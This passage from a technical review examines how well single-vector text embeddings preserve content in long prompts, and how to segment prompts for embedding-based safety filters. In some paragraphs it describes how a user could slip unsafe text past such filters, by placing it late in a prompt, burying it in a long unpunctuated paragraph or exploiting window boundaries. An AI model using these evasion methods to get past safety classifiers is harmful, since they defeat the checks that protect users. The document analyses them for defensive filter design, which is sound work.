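| 10 | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1.4% | under 0.0001% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.07% |

With a thousand possible topics, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm per text, and the detectors miss a similar share of the topics that are present. By this estimate, a small encoder works adequately for prompts on a handful of subjects but poorly for prompts on several dozen. Detectors for related topics would overlap more than random directions do, so the real figures are probably worse.

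All of this depends on requiring a sizeable margin. If any positive gap counts, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to pick out any k topics, however many topics there are in total. Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl found the construction in 1985, and Bangachev and colleagues worked out its margin. It places the n topics at points t along a line and gives each the detector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The dot product of a text vector with a detector is then the value at t of a polynomial of degree 2k, whose coefficients are the numbers in the text vector. Such a polynomial can cross zero 2k times, so it can be positive at any k chosen points and negative at all the others. But the guaranteed margin is only about (2n)⁻²ᵏ. For ten topics out of a thousand, that is below 10⁻⁶⁶, which is too small for any classifier using ordinary computer arithmetic.

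Bangachev and colleagues show that if a rewording moves a text's vector by less than the margin g, every detector still gives the right answer. A long prompt with many topics has a small g even under the best possible encoder, so smaller changes to its vector can change a detector's answer.

### What optimised vectors and real encoders achieve

Weller and colleagues tested how close one can get in practice with an experiment that used no text. They created random vectors for n documents and for every possible pair of them (k = 2), then adjusted all the vectors directly towards the right answers by gradient descent. They raised n until the procedure could no longer get every pair right. It worked for up to 36 documents with 10 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve through these points suggests a breaking point of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for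 4,096, although the latter figure is an extrapolation to about ninety times the largest dimension tested.

The theoretical minimum for pairs is five dimensions, so something other than geometry limited the experiment by Weller and colleagues. They had used InfoNCE, a training objective that makes each relevant document compete with all the others for a share of the total score. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. With up to 240 documents, the sigmoid loss reached a positive margin in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The breaking points that Weller and colleagues found are therefore partly due to the training objective.

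The same paper introduced LIMIT, a test set that is closer to prompt filtering because each document is a short text on many subjects. Its 50,000 documents are profiles of invented people, each about 100 tokens long and listing up to fifty things the person likes. There are 1,000 queries such as "who likes Hawaiian pizza?", and exactly two profiles match each one. All the matches come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair. Each of these profiles matches about 43 queries, so its vector has to encode about 43 separate likes.

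The table shows the share of matching profiles each system found in its top two results when it searched only the 46 profiles, and in its top 100 when it searched all 50,000.

| System | Dimension | 46 profiles, top 2 | 50,000 profiles, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
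| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | word matching | 97.8% | 93.6% |

The first four systems turn each profile into one vector. BM25, a decades-old formula that counts shared words, did well because the queries and profiles use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by almost 90%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly after reading the 46 profiles in one prompt, so the task is not ambiguous.

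Scores rose with dimension. When Weller and colleagues cut Promptriever's vectors to 32 numbers, it found 6.1% of the matches in the small version, compared with 54.3% at full size. Yet the small version does not need thousands of dimensions, because the directly optimised vectors represented all pairs of 46 documents with only 12. Domain mismatch does not explain the low scores either, because an encoder trained on similar queries with other attributes still found at most 2.8% of the matches in its top ten. When trained on the test queries themselves, it found 98% or more, even with 32 dimensions. The encoder could memorise the answers but did not learn a general way to represent every like in a profile.

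Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated these two possible failures on 20 datasets from LIMIT and two other search benchmarks. They left the encoder's document vectors unchanged and computed, for each query, the vector that best picked out its known matches. These ideal query vectors found over 95% of the matches on almost every dataset, even with the 768-dimensional vectors of the small DistilBERT. Query vectors from trained encoders rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the matches for new ones.

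So on these benchmarks the number of dimensions was rarely the obstacle. This doesn't show that the document vectors hold each topic in a usable form, because an ideal query vector is fitted to its own answers. In hundreds of dimensions, one direction can usually single out two known documents just because their vectors differ from the rest, whatever the difference means. A safety classifier needs a direction that also works on prompts it was not trained on.

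Wikum and colleagues also proved that learning can be the bottleneck in principle. They built a task that a small network could solve perfectly, but that would take at least exponential time to learn with any training method that uses only averages over the examples, as common forms of gradient descent roughly do. They call the task contrived and acknowledge that better training might narrow the gap on the real benchmarks.

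### Longer texts need more dimensions

The number of topics in a text is hard to count, and length is a convenient substitute. Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval*, related it to dimension directly. In their simplest model, a text is a list recording which words of the vocabulary it contains, and its score for a query is the number of query words on the list. To compress the list, they multiply it by a random matrix, which leaves d numbers. Suppose one document contains more of the query's words than another. The compressed vectors put the two in the wrong order with a probability of at most β if

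d ≥ 24 · Q · L · ln(4/β)

where Q is the number of distinct words in the query and L the number in the longest document. For a one-word query and an error rate of 5%, documents of 20 distinct words need about 2,100 dimensions, and documents of 200 need about 21,000.

The required dimension is proportional to L because of the same square root as before. Two documents ranked differently differ by at least one query word, but the distance between their lists can be as large as √(2L). Divided by that distance and by the query vector's norm, √Q, the difference in score can be as small as 1/√(2QL). A random projection needs a dimension that grows with the inverse square of this relative margin, so with QL.

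The formula gives a sufficient dimension. Luan and colleagues then measured the dimension needed for random projections of BM25 scores on a collection of Wikipedia text. It was lower than the formula's by a constant factor and rose with document length, as the theory predicts. They caution that trained encoders may need fewer dimensions, because general theorems guarantee only that some sets of vectors are this hard to compress, and real texts may be easier. An encoder may also rank documents correctly without preserving the exact scores.

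Their experiments with trained encoders show the same tendency. They gave BERT-based encoders a string of 5 to 25 words from a Wikipedia passage and had them find the passage among three million, including decoys that differed from the string by a word or two. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Dimension | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
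|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.1 | 53.2 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| 128 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 47.3 |
| 512 | 89.4 | 81.5 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| 768 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 72.9 | 63.0 |

The column headings give the maximum passage length. Longer passages lowered the score at every dimension, and extra dimensions helped more with long passages. At 50 tokens, going from 128 to 768 dimensions added less than 5 points, while at 400 tokens it added almost 16. But 768 dimensions at 400 tokens still scored lower than 32 dimensions at 50 tokens.

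This test requires matching exact words, which most classifiers don't need to do. Luan and colleagues also tested how well vectors could be used to find passages containing the answers to real questions from Google users. At 400 tokens, 768-dimensional vectors scored 7 points higher than 32-dimensional ones on that task, compared with 35 points higher on the exact-words task. The two tasks use different measures, but the contrast suggests that dimension matters less when a rough sense of the content is enough.

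Dividing the same number of values among several vectors can also improve results. Eight vectors of 64 numbers each scored 72.8 on the exact-words task at 400 tokens, against 55.8 for a single vector of 512. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for this advantage by constructing search tasks that need exponentially large single vectors but only polynomially many numbers when each document has several vectors.

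### A verdict is only one bit

The bounds so far apply when a vector must encode the answers to many questions about a text, but a safety filter may need the answer to only one. With two possible outcomes and a margin of 0.1, the sphere-packing formula gives a bound of log 2 / log 11, or about 0.3 dimensions, so a single coordinate is enough.

A 384-dimensional embedding can use a single coordinate to record whether a text is safe. For example, the first coordinate can be +0.3 for an unsafe text and −0.3 for a safe one, with the other 383 shrunk by about 5% to keep the vector's length at 1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate then separates the two classes with a margin of 0.3, whether the text has eight tokens or 8,000. The other coordinates can still represent the topic almost as well as before. None of the theorems rules out an encoder that produces such vectors.

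A short, fixed list of harm categories also fits in the vector. If each of c categories has its own coordinate, set to +1/√c or −1/√c, the margin is 1/√c for any combination of categories, which is 0.22 for twenty categories. In the ablation by Zheng and colleagues, the accuracy of their filter hardly changed between 256 and 1,536 dimensions, which is consistent with this.

The difficulty then lies in training the encoder. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on examples labelled by harm, which trains it to use part of the vector for the verdict. For long prompts, the encoder would also have to learn to produce a strong value in the verdict's coordinate when only 20 of 400 tokens are unsafe. An encoder that averages its tokens could do this if its layers spread the signal to other tokens before pooling, or if the unsafe tokens got very large values. Whether training on short prompts produces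 either effect would have to be tested.

The bounds matter more when an operator uses a general-purpose encoder unmodified, as Ahmed and colleagues did in Reflex-Guard. Such an encoder isn't trained to single out harm, so it has no coordinate reserved for harassment, which shares the vector's dimensions with hotels, trains and every other topic. If the encoder treats all topics alike, the margin for each is at most about 1/(2√k), which falls as the prompt covers more topics.

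They also matter when there are many categories or when someone chooses the categories after the encoder is trained. A company might store the vectors of its users' prompts and decide a year later to search them for a new type of fraud. The search can work only if the vectors already preserve the relevant distinction, along with thousands of others that nobody has asked about yet. The LIMIT profiles present the same problem because any like can be a query, and the best single-vector encoder found fewer than one in five of the matching profiles in its top hundred results.

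## Experiments on how much of a long text survives in one vector

The bounds on dimension describe the best possible vectors, and the LIMIT test covers one unusual kind of document. Researchers have also tested real encoders on ordinary text, most directly by trying to rebuild a text from its vector alone.

### Rebuilding a text from its vector

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs a text from its vector. A language model first guesses the text. The program then runs the guess through the same encoder, and a second model uses the resulting vector, the original vector and their difference to rewrite the guess. This correction step repeats up to 50 times. The program can also use beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and continues with those whose vectors are closest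 to the original.

Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the 768-number vectors produced by the encoder GTR-base. Its first guess alone recovered none exactly. From vectors produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8.0% of passages that averaged 81 tokens.

Part of that fall occurs because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. If every token had the same independent chance of being wrong, 60.9% exact recovery at 32 tokens would correspond to an error rate of about 1.6% per token, and exact recovery at 81 tokens would be 28%. The observed 8% corresponds to an error rate of 3.1% per token, so the error rate also roughly doubled.

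Morris and colleagues also measured the overlap between recovered and true tokens, regardless of order, on a range of search collections. A score of 100 would mean every token was right. They cut all texts at 128 tokens.

| Collection | Average tokens | First guess | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 73.8 | 98.6 |
| Signal-1M news | 24 | 49.5 | 92.5 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 54.1 | 86.1 |
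| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| FiQA financial posts | 104 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 34.8 | 51.5 |

Recovery falls steadily with length, but the collections also differ in subject. A nutrition collection with almost the same average length as TREC-News scored 64.8, so subject alone can account for a 13-point difference.

Reconstruction rates are lower bounds on what a vector contains, because a failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is missing. With beam search, exact recovery from the same GTR-base vectors rose from 40.6% to 92.0%. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran a version of the program that takes less compute, with at most five corrections and no beam search. It recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base vectors, even though the passages were just 60 to 80 characters long.

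Elaasar and Lopes also tested newer encoders. From the 1,536-number vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 14.4% of the Wikipedia passages, 24.5% of general instructions to a chatbot and 47.4% of health-related instructions. They suspect that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" made the health questions easier to recover. A language model can guess part of such a question without any vector, and Elaasar and Lopes ran no control with a missing or shuffled vector to measure how much. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the key content of texts, though not always the wording, without training a program for each encoder.

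Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, decoded texts, including some longer than 128 tokens, from the vector that one of a language model's inner layers computes for the last input token. As with first-token pooling, one token's vector has to represent the whole text, although this vector is not a sentence embedding. As a control, they trained the decoder on vectors paired with unrelated texts. Its performance collapsed, so the decoder trained on the correct pairs was not just writing plausible Wikipedia prose.

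With Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the word overlap between original and recovered texts was about 0.60 for texts of 8 tokens and 0.36 for texts of 64, where 1 is perfect. With a smaller Llama model, it was 0.46 at 16 tokens and 0.30 at both 128 and 256. The recovered texts kept the topic better than the wording. Even at the longest lengths, a language model that compared the topics of the two texts gave an average score of at least 0.68 out of 1. Details such as numbers could change, however. In one example, a passage about the submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film, which listed 18 films, was recovered as a passage about the 80th awards and 14 films.

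If a prompt is harmful throughout, its vector probably keeps the harmful topic that a safety filter needs to detect. But the insulting line in the travel itinerary is a detail in a text about something else. The reconstruction tests do not show whether such a line would survive, because they used ordinary passages, most of which covered only one subject.

### What a vector could hold

Encoders might store far less in their vectors than the vectors have room for. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) worked without an encoder. They placed a single vector at the start of a language model's input and, keeping the model fixed, adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. They optimised a separate vector for each text.

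Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a novel from one vector with at least 99% of tokens correct, and up to 792 tokens of random words. Smaller models reproduced less, down to 80 tokens of a novel for a model with 160 million parameters. The amount of uncertainty that the vector removed was nearly constant for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 4,500 and 4,900 bits on novels, fan fiction and random words. Text that is more predictable to the model takes fewer bits per token, so more of it fits. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens, compared with 512 for one.

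Kuratov and colleagues also give a simple upper limit on the number of tokens L that a vector can encode:

L ≤ d · b / log₂ V

Here d is the dimension, b the number of bits per coordinate and V the vocabulary size. A small encoder's vector of 384 coordinates at 16 bits each holds 6,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the limit is about 362 tokens. The 400-token itinerary would nearly fit word for word, even without a language model to compress the predictable parts.

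Kuratov and colleagues measured 99% accuracy while letting the model see the correct preceding tokens each time it predicted the next one. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that when the model had to continue from its own output, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy at 1,568 tokens fell from 99.96% to 40%. The few errors left at 99% accuracy clustered in the first two tokens, where a mistake usually corrupted everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues therefore added one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer get a perfect result, which still gave an average of 1,438 tokens.

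A vector from which a model can reproduce a text perfectly can be useless for other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors before the original text in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% (random guessing would score 25%), even though the model could still read the passage. In a test that required written answers, the vectors reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector in the same place did little damage.

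In the same study, vectors optimised for the same text at different learning rates ended up far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. A linear classifier can only work if texts that share a property lie on the same side of a boundary, and here even a single text had no fixed location. The amount of text recovered also depended on the model decoding the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, it could reproduce 119 tokens from one vector, compared with 625 for eight layers and 774 for all 36. Logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum, is much less powerful than even one of these layers.

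The capacity of a vector, the content an encoder puts into it and the part a simple classifier can use are thus three different quantities. A vector can hold more than a thousand tokens when researchers optimise it specifically for one text and one reader model. Encoders store the exact wording of a few dozen tokens, and perhaps more that the decoding programs failed to extract. Neither figure measures how much of the content a simple classifier can use.

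In a privacy experiment, Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of GTR-base vectors. The quality of the text reconstructed from the vectors dropped to 13% of its original level, but search results got only 2% worse. The exact wording evidently depends on small details spread across all 768 coordinates, while search depends on coarser features.

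That noise would barely affect a linear classifier, because the raw score changes only when the embedding moves along the classifier's weight vector w. The noise shifts the score by about 0.01 · ‖w‖. Under plain averaging, the insulting line moves the itinerary's normalised vector by about 0.06, so it could shift the score by up to 0.06 · ‖w‖, reaching that maximum only if w pointed in the direction of the move. If w were at right angles to the move, the score would not change, however accurately a decoder could recover the line.

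### Length or mixed content

The vectors of long texts tend to lie close together, which makes the texts harder to tell apart. Researchers disagree about whether this is caused by length itself or by the greater variety of content that usually comes with it. The answer matters for prompt filters because, if length alone were the cause, a long prompt on one subject would be as hard to classify as an equally long one on several.

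Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, attribute embedding collapse to text length and the attention mechanism. In each layer of a transformer, attention replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it. Repeated averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that this smoothing is stronger in longer texts, so that after many layers the vectors keep little except what all the tokens have in common.

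TempScale, a proposed remedy for excessive smoothing, adjusts how evenly attention spreads its weights and needs no retraining. It improved results by 0.94% on MTEB, a broad benchmark for embeddings, and by 1.10% on LongEmbed, which tests search in long documents. If excessive smoothing were the main reason long texts are hard to embed, we might expect a larger gain, but TempScale may only partly correct the smoothing.

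*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) reports a related effect. As texts get longer, the outputs of attention vary less from one text to another. But the argument assumes that each text is a string of independently drawn tokens. Such a text has no subject, and a longer one is a more thorough mixture, so length and mixing increase together. If a text were one sentence repeated, averaging would give the same result at every length.

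Real text has a milder version of the same problem. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With a BGE encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words. The authors and topics were the same at every length, but the longer versions included content that the shorter ones lacked.

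If each 150-word vector were the average of fifteen unrelated ten-word pieces, the formula for averages of random vectors, mS / (1 + (m − 1)S), would predict a similarity of 0.93. The measured similarity was 0.612, which is what an average of only two unrelated pieces would produce. Either the comments mostly keep to one subject or the encoder does not average their pieces evenly, and the experiment cannot show which.

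Gao and colleagues split texts into sentences and lengthened each sentence in three ways: by repeating it, by adding the sentences that follow it, or by adding random sentences from the same collection. Repetition adds length but no new content. They made versions of two, five and ten sentences and measured the mean distance between the resulting vectors.

With bge-large and abstracts of scientific papers, repetition reduced the mean distance between vectors slowly, and adding the sentences that came next in the text reduced it faster. Adding random sentences had the largest effect, reducing the distance about three times as much as repetition did between one sentence and ten. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, both kinds of new content also brought the vectors closer together than repetition did.

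The three ten-sentence versions are about equally long, so this is good evidence that mixed content crowds vectors more than length does. It also shows that length has an effect of its own. Under plain averaging, a sentence repeated ten times has the same vector as the sentence alone, so the averaging theory that Gao and colleagues propose predicts no change. But the measured fall for the repeated sentence was about a third of the fall for random mixtures, so something else in the encoder must explain it. One candidate is the smoothing that Zhou and colleagues describe. Another is that the same sentence rarely appears ten times in a row in training data, so encoders may handle it oddly.

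Gao and colleagues then tested whether crowding harms search. For each of 1,000 sentences, they found the nearest neighbours in the original collection and in the lengthened one, and measured how many the two sets shared. When they lengthened texts by repetition, the top result almost always stayed the same, even at ten copies. When they added new content instead, it stayed the same in about 70% of cases at two sentences and in fewer at ten. They conclude that crowding hurts search only when it comes from mixing content.

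The test probably overstates the harm. When each sentence is joined to the next, every sentence appears in two entries, and with ten sentences per entry it appears in ten. Random mixing has the same effect on average, because each ten-sentence entry draws nine extra sentences from the collection. To compare two collections, the score has to match entries by position, so it would count only the entry that begins with the sentence as correct. A search that returned one of the other nine would count as a failure, even though that entry contains the sentence. This may explain part of the drop below 100%, and its effect would grow with the number of sentences per entry. Repetition does not create such duplicates, so the comparison favours it.

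The experiment does not show how much of the crowding comes from attention and how much from pooling, since both average over the text. A typical mixed prompt, such as a travel plan with one hostile line, is also much less varied than ten random sentences and much more varied than one sentence repeated ten times. Crowding reduces the distances between whole texts, but this may not matter much to a classifier, which can separate two tightly packed groups if they differ consistently along one direction.

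### Why the opening counts for more

Lee and colleagues found that encoders tend to give earlier sentences more weight. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (*Dwell in the Beginning*, 2024) traced this preference through the training of an encoder with about 220 million parameters that reads up to 2,048 tokens. They took 1,130 search queries from MS MARCO for which they could locate the relevant passage in the right document. They moved that passage to each of ten evenly spaced positions, from the start of the document to the end, and repeated the search each time.

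Search improved when the passage was at the beginning and got worse when it was anywhere else. RepLLaMA, an encoder with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Language models that generate text often lose information in the middle of their input but recover towards the end, whereas search did not recover in this way.

Coelho and colleagues also tested the model after each stage of training. After ordinary language-model training, in which the model fills in missing words, it showed no noticeable preference for any part of a text. A preference for the early parts appeared after the next stage, which trained the encoder to give similar vectors to two random excerpts from the same document. When they then cut documents into ten equal parts, each document's vector was most similar to the vectors of its early parts. This happened both when the encoder produced the vector from a single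 output token and when it averaged all the token vectors (mean pooling).

The excerpts came from all parts of the documents with equal probability, so the sampling did not favour openings. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the preference for openings came from the documents, because web pages and news stories often put their most representative content first. The final stage of training, which used MS MARCO's own queries, strengthened the preference because half of the relevant passages in that collection begin within the first 746 characters.

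Newer encoders with longer input limits show the same bias. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, tested two multilingual encoders that accept 8,192 tokens, mGTE, which uses first-token pooling, and jina-v3, which uses mean pooling. They joined three to six unrelated Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each into one document and embedded it with the articles in every possible order, so that the articles' content could not explain differences between positions. They measured the similarity between the document's vector and each article's own vector.

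| Encoder | Language | First of 3 articles | Last of 3 | First of 6 | Last of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE | English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| mGTE | German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| jina-v3 | English | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| jina-v3 | German | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The first article had the highest similarity in all of these cases, and in most of them the largest drop came between the first article and the second, with smaller changes after that. The lower figures may overstate how much of an article the vector retains. Two unrelated texts often have a similarity well above 0 (random sentences average 0.42 with bge-large), so a similarity of 0.43 with the last German article might mean that mGTE's vector contains almost nothing specific to that article.

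The similarities for jina-v3 allow a rough estimate of each article's weight in the average. If the articles' vectors are at right angles, their similarities to the average are proportional to their weights, and the squares of the similarities add up to 1. With three articles the squares add up to 1.10 in English and 1.03 in German, so right angles are a fair approximation. On that assumption, the first article has about 1.6 times the weight of each later one in English and about 2.3 times in German. In the simple averaging model, the insulting line needed more than 9.5 times the weight of the travel plans. By this estimate, moving the line to the top of the itinerary would help, but it would still have far too little weight. However, the estimate is for whole articles, and the first few tokens may have a larger advantage.

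There is some evidence that they do. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that in mGTE, the special first token, which becomes the text's vector, gave more attention to the first 128 tokens of text than to any later block of the same size. Attention did not match the measured similarities in every detail. Based on this finding, they adjusted the encoder so that every block received the same total attention, which required running it twice but no further training. The adjusted vector represented the later articles better and the first one less well. They tested this adjustment mainly on mGTE and did not thoroughly measure whether it improves search.

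In jina-v3, some of the loss occurs before pooling. Schuhmacher and colleagues averaged only the token vectors that belonged to one article inside a longer document and compared the average with the vector of the same article encoded alone. The first article kept most of its original meaning, and later articles kept less. Splitting the document after the encoder has read it whole would therefore not fully undo this loss.

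When Schuhmacher and colleagues combined articles in different languages, both encoders represented English articles well in any position but later German articles much worse. An unsafe passage in a language the encoder represents less well may therefore have an especially weak influence on the vector when it follows a long English opening, although the study did not test harmful text.

A user could exploit these effects by putting a passage late in the prompt to get it past a filter, but the size of the advantage is unknown. The position studies measured similarity or search quality, and none trained a safety classifier on the vectors. Similarity does not show how well a vector preserved the few coordinates that distinguish abuse from travel advice. Training on texts with unsafe passages in every position could teach a classifier to respond to weaker signals from the end of a prompt, provided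 the encoder had kept them.

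## Ways of cutting a prompt into segments

Cutting a prompt into segments lets a filter classify a passage with little text around it, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the passage's signal. It also lets the filter handle prompts longer than the encoder's input limit, and it gives text near the end of a prompt its own vector, which helps because encoders tend to give late text little weight. Cutting requires extra computation, and the amount depends on how the filter chooses where to cut. Most of the research comes from work on search engines, whose developers call this step chunking.

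### Fixed windows

The simplest method makes every segment W tokens long, whatever the content. To avoid splitting a short passage between two windows, each window repeats the last O tokens of the one before it. A new window then starts every W − O tokens, and a text of n tokens needs

windows = ⌈(n − W) / (W − O)⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Any passage of up to O + 1 tokens lies whole in at least one window. To see why, take the last window that starts at or before the passage's first token. It starts at most W − O − 1 tokens earlier, because otherwise the next window would already have begun, so at least O + 1 of its tokens remain for the passage. A cut may split a longer passage, but if the passage has m tokens and m is no larger than W, some window still contains at least (m + O)/2 of them.

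If W is 256, O is 64 and the prompt has 6,000 tokens, the filter needs 31 windows and the encoder reads 7,920 tokens, about a third more than the prompt contains. This can still be less work than encoding the whole prompt at once, because standard attention compares 36 million pairs of tokens in the whole prompt but only about 2 million in the windows.

A 40-token unsafe passage makes up 0.7% of this prompt and 16% of its 256-token window. Under the averaging model, the filter would still miss it because its share of the window is below the one-third threshold. To catch it, the window would have to be shorter than 120 tokens, or shorter than 60 for the 20-token insulting line in the itinerary. The 256-token window still makes the passage much easier to catch. If safe text scores −2, the passage has to score above +10.8 to be caught in its window, compared with +298 in the uncut prompt.

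The table compares four settings for the same 6,000-token prompt.

| Window | Overlap | Number of windows | Tokens read | Longest passage sure to stay whole | Share of a 40-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 11 | 11,120 | 513 | 4% |
| 256 | 128 | 46 | 11,760 | 129 | 16% |
| 256 | 64 | 31 | 7,920 | 65 | 16% |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 9,960 | 41 | 40% |

The number of tokens read depends mainly on the proportion of overlap, so short windows take little more compute than long ones. But short windows produce more scores, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. The 1,024-token setting comes from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guardrail with downloadable weights and uses the distance between window starts to trade compute against coverage. *Progressive Temporal Window Widening* (2016) gives an even shorter proof of the guarantee for windows that overlap by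 half. If the text is divided into blocks of b tokens and every two neighbouring blocks form a window, a passage of at most b tokens touches no more than two neighbouring blocks, so one window contains it.

Overlap between windows matters more for a safety filter than for a search engine. Without it, a cut between 256-token windows splits a 40-token passage in 15% of its possible positions, and a user who knows the window length can choose one of those positions. At worst, each window contains only 20 tokens of the passage, or 8% of the window. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, a classifier for attempts to override a language model's instructions, accepts up to 512 tokens. In its documentation, Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

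*Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) tested search with windows that shared 32 or 64 tokens with the previous one. This overlap increased the amount of text to embed by 10% to 26%. On English articles, search retrieved 3.0 points less of the relevant evidence with the 32-token overlap and 3.9 points less with the 64-token overlap, although only the second difference was clearly larger than chance. Duplicated text probably took up part of the limited space for results. A safety filter classifies every window, so it has no such limit.

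### Sentences, paragraphs and markup

A filter can instead split a prompt at the ends of sentences or paragraphs, at changes of speaker in a chat, or at headings and other markup. If it classified every sentence separately, the insulting line would be its own segment, with an unsafe share of 100%, and the encoder would read no part of the text twice. A 6,000-token prompt made of 20-token sentences gives 300 segments, and BERT-style encoders add two special tokens to each, increasing the total by 10%. But a single sentence may lack the context that makes it harmful or harmless.

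A common compromise is to fill each segment up to a maximum length and then move the cut to the end of a sentence. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* that this simple method was noticeably slower than cutting plain windows.

Paragraph breaks don't always mark a change in content. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, points out that writers often use them just to break up the page, as in newspaper columns, and that paragraphing conventions differ between genres and languages.

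Cutting at headings and sections can produce very long segments. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), cutting by document structure gave 911 segments, compared with 4,014 for fixed-size cuts of the same documents. The structural version suits a search engine because it needed less than a quarter of the storage and had the fastest lookups. But its segments were roughly four times as long on average, so a short unsafe passage would be about four times as diluted.

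Users also control where the natural breaks in a prompt fall. Someone who wants to hide a line can put it in a 6,000-token paragraph with no full stops, so a filter that splits on punctuation also needs a maximum segment length and a way to cut longer segments into windows.

Cutting at natural breaks can save computation when a user edits a long text and submits it again. With fixed windows, a word inserted near the top shifts every later window, so the encoder has to process all of them again. For the English articles in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, each revision required re-embedding 57% of the text on average with fixed windows and 38% with cuts at paragraph breaks. A filter that stored the scores of unchanged segments could save a similar amount.

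### TextTiling and its descendants

Topic segmentation tries to place the cuts where the subject changes. TextTiling, the classic method, rests on the observation that a new subject brings new words. It works in five steps:

1. Remove common words such as "the", reduce the rest to their roots, and divide the text into sequences of 20 tokens.
2. At each gap between two sequences, count the words in the ten sequences before it and the ten after it, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts.
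3. Smooth the resulting curve by averaging each value with its neighbours.
4. Give each gap a depth score. Climb the curve from the gap to the nearest peak on each side, and add up the two rises.
5. Cut at the gaps whose depth exceeds a cutoff, such as the average depth minus half a standard deviation, and move each cut to the nearest paragraph break.

Here is a small example, with single sentences instead of 20-token sequences, blocks of two sentences and no smoothing. After the common words are gone, the six sentences contain:

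1. train, Lisbon, ticket
2. train, Porto, ticket
3. train, ticket, seat
4. soup, onion, garlic
5. soup, garlic, salt
6. soup, onion, salt

At the gap after sentence 2, the block before has "train" and "ticket" twice each and "Lisbon" and "Porto" once each. The block after has six different words once each, including "train" and "ticket". The similarity is (2 + 2) / √(10 × 6) = 0.52. The other gaps are scored the same way, except that the block at each end of the text has only one sentence.

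| Gap after sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Depth score | 0 | 0.21 | 1.46 | 0.21 | 0 |

The valley after sentence 3 is 0.73 deep on each side, so its depth score is 1.46. The gaps after sentences 2 and 4 also pass the cutoff of 0.10, but TextTiling requires at least three sequences between two cuts, so it makes only one cut, between trains and soup.

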